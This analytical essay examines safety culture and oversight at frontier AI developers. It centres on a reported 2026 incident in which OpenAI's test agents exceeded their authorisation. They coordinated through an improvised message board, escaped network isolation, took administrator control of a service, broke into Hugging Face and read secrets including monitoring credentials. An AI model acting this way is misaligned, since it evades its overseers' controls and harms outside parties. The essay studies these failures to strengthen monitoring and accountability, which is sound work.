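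Other ratings depend even more on documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what 12 companies' safety frameworks commit them to do. Stelling and Murray work for SaferAI, a non-profit whose indicators the Future of Life Institute also used to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker confirmation than it seems.

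### Auditors with access to staff

An assessor needs access inside a company to learn how its people behave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against outside standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its computing power.

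Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can vouch mainly for a particular AI system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, and at the highest they could rule out any serious deception. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and want the leading developers to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible.

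In the audit, automated tools would monitor a model's behaviour continuously, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would periodically study in depth what changes more slowly, including safety culture. The IAEA's interval of two or three years between full assessments may be too long for a company whose staff and models change quickly. At Davis-Besse, some departments' survey answers worsened within months. The dismissals at OpenAI could have changed within a week what people were willing to say, so a disputed dismissal from a safety team would be a good reason for an early review.

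Brundage and colleagues also try to protect the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. The board would get the full report and the public a summary, which would tell the public more about AI developers than INPO discloses about American nuclear plants. Some of the proposal's nearly 50 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from it. The proposal is still worth considering, but this conflict of interest is a reason to have someone oversee the auditors, as Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

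On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

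OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his colleagues two days after the signing. Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then punished people for doing so. That would be damning if Korbak's account is right, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Either way, an outside evaluator learns most from employees who talk freely, and employees are unlikely to do that if they are unsure what they may disclose. A company could solve much of this problem by telling its staff in writing what they can share with an evaluator and promising not to discipline them for sharing it.

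The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a safety standards body that would operate without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. INPO, the US nuclear industry's own standards body, is a precedent, but it works alongside a regulator that can shut down a plant.

### What an anonymous survey would add

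Staff who resign in protest or agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample. Contented employees rarely say so in public, and some unhappy ones keep quiet to protect their shares or careers. Confidentiality also stops those who do speak from giving details that others could check. The criticisms of OpenAI still deserve some weight, because people in different jobs have made much the same complaint over several years. But these people may have influenced each other, and nobody outside the company knows how many of their colleagues would agree.

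An anonymous survey of all staff could answer that question if the company published the response rate. If a developer with 3,000 employees asked whether they could raise safety concerns without fear, and 70% of those who replied said yes, readers would need the response rate to work out how many employees that was.

| Replies | Response rate | Replied "yes" | Possible share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
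| 2,400 | 80% | 1,680 | 56% to 76% |
| 900 | 30% | 630 | 21% to 91% |

The low end of each range assumes that everyone who did not reply would have said no, and the high end assumes that they would all have said yes. If 70% of 2,400 replies are yes, a majority of staff feel safe to speak even at the low end. If only 900 people reply, the same 70% could come from a company where four in five staff do not feel safe to speak.

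The company would also need to report each group separately, as in the invented nuclear plant, but it could combine very small teams so that nobody could tell who said what. An outside organisation would be better suited to run the survey, because staff who fear retaliation may not trust their employer's promise of anonymity. Repeating the same questions every year could also show whether events such as the October dismissals had made people more afraid.

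Good scores would not show that the company was safe, any more than they did on Snorre A. AI researchers who feel free to speak may still overlook a danger that nobody around them recognises.

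## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: warnings and decisions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both are mostly about the agents, but they also give dates for what staff noticed beforehand and what they decided. Outsiders seldom see how people at a frontier AI developer respond to a warning.

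### Three signals in six weeks

An internal team noticed the first signs in late May. It saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, although they were supposed to work alone, and agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI does not say in its technical report whom the team told or whether anyone considered stopping the work.

On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using an internal software service as an improvised message board and to move around the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test.

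The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed the credentials the agents had exploited, blocked the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

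According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet the on-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen an agent using it more than five weeks earlier. The leaders saw a compromised piece of software and repaired it. If they had put the May and June observations together, they might have realised that the agents kept finding ways round their restrictions and would probably find another. The repair also happened to wipe the message board, which removed the most visible sign of the wider problem.

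### How OpenAI found out about the break-in

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data.

On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert about the company's own network. The alert at first seemed unrelated, but staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role the next day. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened.

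Stopping the agents also took a while. Responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, during which agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI reported that the models involved were shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that staff had found still running.

Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from OpenAI. It asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, but only their behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The independent review therefore did not cover what staff did in May, on 27 June or on 5 July. INSAG had a similar problem when it reviewed the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

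In its summary, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report published the same day, it says only that they "could have". It also said it was still reviewing the practices behind those responses.

### Warnings to executives

Another warning came to light a month later. Months before the incident, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times reported that it had seen messages about this, in a story republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees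 said the company added no security measures. Marcus (2026) reproduces that passage of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

This is the clearest evidence of production pressure in the case. It is stronger than most staff testimony because reporters saw emails instead of relying on people's memories. But the published extracts do not show that the emails were about the tests that went wrong in July. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a release date cannot have been the reason for hurrying that model. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, also took part.

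OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but accepted that it needed to improve its safety work faster. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, includes his reply. It adds that employees say the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions, while Altman is not deeply involved. Independent researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports of flaws that exposed internal messages, code and users' chats. OpenAI says it acts on such reports promptly.

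Other staff had complained about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Five people told Reuters that employees raised their concerns with top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and is among the most targeted organisations in the world.

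Because these complaints were about spies and thieves, they are weak evidence that anyone foresaw the July incident, in which AI agents got out. But they do suggest that people who asked for slower, safer work had been getting much the same answer for years.

### The likeness to Challenger

NASA and Thiokol explained each damaged seal separately, and OpenAI's staff did the same with their warnings, treating one underlying problem as an oddity in May, a side effect of a test in June and a software fault in July. In both cases the first warning was already serious. A single scorched O-ring showed that the seal did not work as intended, and a single breach showed the same about the barrier meant to keep OpenAI's agents off the internet.

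Information also failed to reach people higher up. Marshall's superiors did not know about the launch constraint, and OpenAI's incident leaders did not know about the message board. The people who identified the message board on 27 June were themselves responding to a security alert, so they may have been close to the incident leaders in the reporting chain.

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July resembles NASA's decision to keep flying after a nozzle joint's primary ring failed to seal in April 1985. Mulloy blamed a weak leak check, which crews had since strengthened, and OpenAI likewise found and fixed a specific weakness before restarting. Both repairs may have been sensible, but it was a mistake to treat them as settling whether the joint, or the test environment, could still be relied on.

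The burden of proof is harder to compare. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that flying was unsafe. OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that stopping "was not required", which suggests the test would continue unless someone gave a good reason to stop it. But this is one phrase in a report written two months later, and OpenAI has not published the reasoning behind the advice. The staff may have looked for evidence that continuing was safe and thought they had found it.

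The executives' reply to the two employees is more like the teleconference, because the warning reached people with the power to act and they cited the schedule.

### Where the likeness fails

The Challenger's seals had problems over more than four years of flights, but less than seven weeks passed between the first observation in late May and the break-in, so staff had little time to get used to what they were seeing. The decision of 27 June may simply have been a misjudgement by a few people on call that day.

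There is also no public record of managers at OpenAI repeatedly and formally accepting the risk, as happened in the NASA reviews where Vaughan found normalisation of deviance. As far as the published record shows, nobody with authority at OpenAI formally reviewed the May observations. Another review might have achieved little at NASA, which already had many, but at OpenAI even a simple meeting before the restart with the people involved in May and June might have changed the decision.

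The behaviour was also new; OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. The test asked agents to hack software, so some alarming activity was normal, which gave responders an innocent explanation for the alert. These are fair excuses for failing to predict what the agents would do next, but weaker ones for carrying on after the agents had got past their restrictions, because staff could see that the isolation had failed without understanding the agents' behaviour.

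Nobody died, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face lost control of credentials, some internal data and four private code collections. An on-call engineer making a decision about a software test had less reason to expect a disaster than a manager launching seven people into space.

Hindsight can distort judgements of both cases. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless.

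### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders no longer need to show that the activity is dangerous before they stop it, an approach similar to the one the IAEA's harmonised model recommends.

Agents read the stored secrets about two hours and forty minutes after the alert of 19 July. Under the rule, even if OpenAI had taken 30 minutes to notify someone and another 30 to decide, a pause could have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the secrets.

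The rule is less certain to have worked on 27 June. The responders that day had established that the activity was real, so under a strict reading they should have paused. But they had an explanation for it, and busy people can easily treat an explained alert as a false one. The rule is also part of a system of software monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions, whereas the alerts of June and July came from a separate security tool.

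OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company had used the investigation to make its reviews better at detecting this type of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is weaker evidence than catching something new. A warning also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not prevent the break-in two weeks later.

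False alarms will test the rule more than real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every 1,000 severe alerts are real, and that responders pause for nine of those and clear 80% of the 990 false alerts in time. They will also pause for the remaining 198 false alerts, which is 22 needless pauses for every useful one. If managers complain about the needless pauses, responders will learn to clear alerts faster, and the rule will gradually stop working without anyone changing it. Navy officers did not punish such mistakes on the flight deck.

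### The pauses and the autumn measures

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked the company's new safeguards to the incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI stressed that the changes were more than a reaction to the break-in. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. One person told Reuters that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security that month.

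A second pause is better evidence of a change in habits. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In late May, work had continued after staff saw unauthorised internet access. A pause that nobody outside the company was waiting for would be stronger evidence, however, because this one came under heavy public scrutiny.

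On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November it introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

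Most of these measures are procedures or technical controls. The table matches them with the summer's failures and lists what an assessor could check to see whether habits had also changed.

| Measure | Earlier failure | Evidence of changed habits |
|---|---|---|
| Pause unless an alert is shown to be false in 30 minutes | The test continued after 27 June | Managers back people who paused for a false alarm |
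| Clear rules on who can stop or restart a run | The restart of 7 July | Someone has refused a restart that others wanted |
| Rules for passing on worrying behaviour | Leaders did not know what colleagues had seen | Staff outside security report oddities, and leaders hear within days |
| Safety documentation and reviews | Nobody had to show that continuing was safe | A weak safety case has delayed a run |
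| Offline training and automatic stops | Agents reached the internet | Staff do not ask for exceptions when work is late |

The automatic stop in the last row depends least on culture, because it works even if the person on call is tired or afraid of annoying a colleague. That is a good reason to have one, although people still decide when to switch it off.

OpenAI promised in August to clarify decision rights, such as who can pause work, isolate a system or approve a restart. This would fix an obvious weakness, but its August documents do not name the posts that will hold these rights. They mention the option to end an experiment only for responders called out by an alert, so the team that noticed the trouble in May would still have had to persuade somebody else to act.

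The safety reviews create a new risk for OpenAI. If its staff write a safety case for every training run, they may start to cite the last run's minor breaches as evidence that such breaches are tolerable, as NASA's reviewers did with O-ring damage. An outside reviewer could check for this by comparing each new case with the original limits instead of the previous case.

The decisions to pause have more to do with culture than the written rules do, because staff can see that pausing delays OpenAI in a race with its competitors. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company announced a new internal process for reporting safety issues in September, when it disclosed six more incidents. Whether staff use the process will depend on how they think the company treats people who speak up, and the disputed dismissals in October may have affected their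 view.

None of the measures is a self-assessment of culture. The unfinished review of how staff responded could become a small one if the reviewers asked the people on call on 27 June what they thought would happen if they stopped the test. If staff thought the test was harmless, the remedy would be very different than if they feared getting into trouble for stopping it.

### Disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

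Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents. Meta said a contractor, Irregular, had wrongly given a model internet access during tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said a misconfiguration by Irregular was involved in three cases where Anthropic's models hacked outside companies. Irregular replied that it had resolved the problems and was writing new standards for such tests. Google has disclosed a similar incident too, according to the Chinese summary of the New York Times story.

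A contractor's mistake can explain how the models got onto the internet, but not why the developers did not notice sooner. Anthropic announced that it had found evidence of its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It deserves credit if it went looking for them, but the timing also means that its ordinary monitoring had missed break-ins at real companies.

OpenAI has disclosed more such incidents than the other companies. This could mean that its controls are worse, that its models behave worse, or that it looks harder for incidents and discloses more of them. Comparing the companies by their number of incidents would discourage disclosure, and the law does not yet remove this disincentive. The EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, so it may not cover the unreleased research model behind most of the July break-in (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals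 could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

### "Rogue" agents and responsible managers

Companies and journalists have often described the agents as "rogue" or "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that these words draw attention away from the people in charge. They see the incident as a set of "conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards", for which a company can be held responsible. They count 64 days from the first observation in May to the shutdown of the last model on 29 July, and list the points at which OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests.

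Their argument is persuasive about the decisions. People chose to let the test run on 27 June and to restart it on 7 July, however strangely the agents behaved. Blaming the agents could shield OpenAI's managers, just as blaming Chernobyl's operators at first shielded the reactor's designers.

But some of their wording goes beyond the evidence. They write that OpenAI's staff ignored the warning signs in May and overrode the alert in June, while the company's report establishes only that a team observed the activity and that responders investigated the alert and let the test continue. They also treat questions about the agents' behaviour as something of a distraction. However, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking out of their restrictions, which investigators would miss if they looked only at the safeguards. This finding also concerns management, because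 people designed the training and decided how closely to watch it.

A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena and other states have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. If investigators obtain staff messages from late May, from 27 June and from before the restart, they could establish who knew about the earlier signals and whether anyone argued for stopping.
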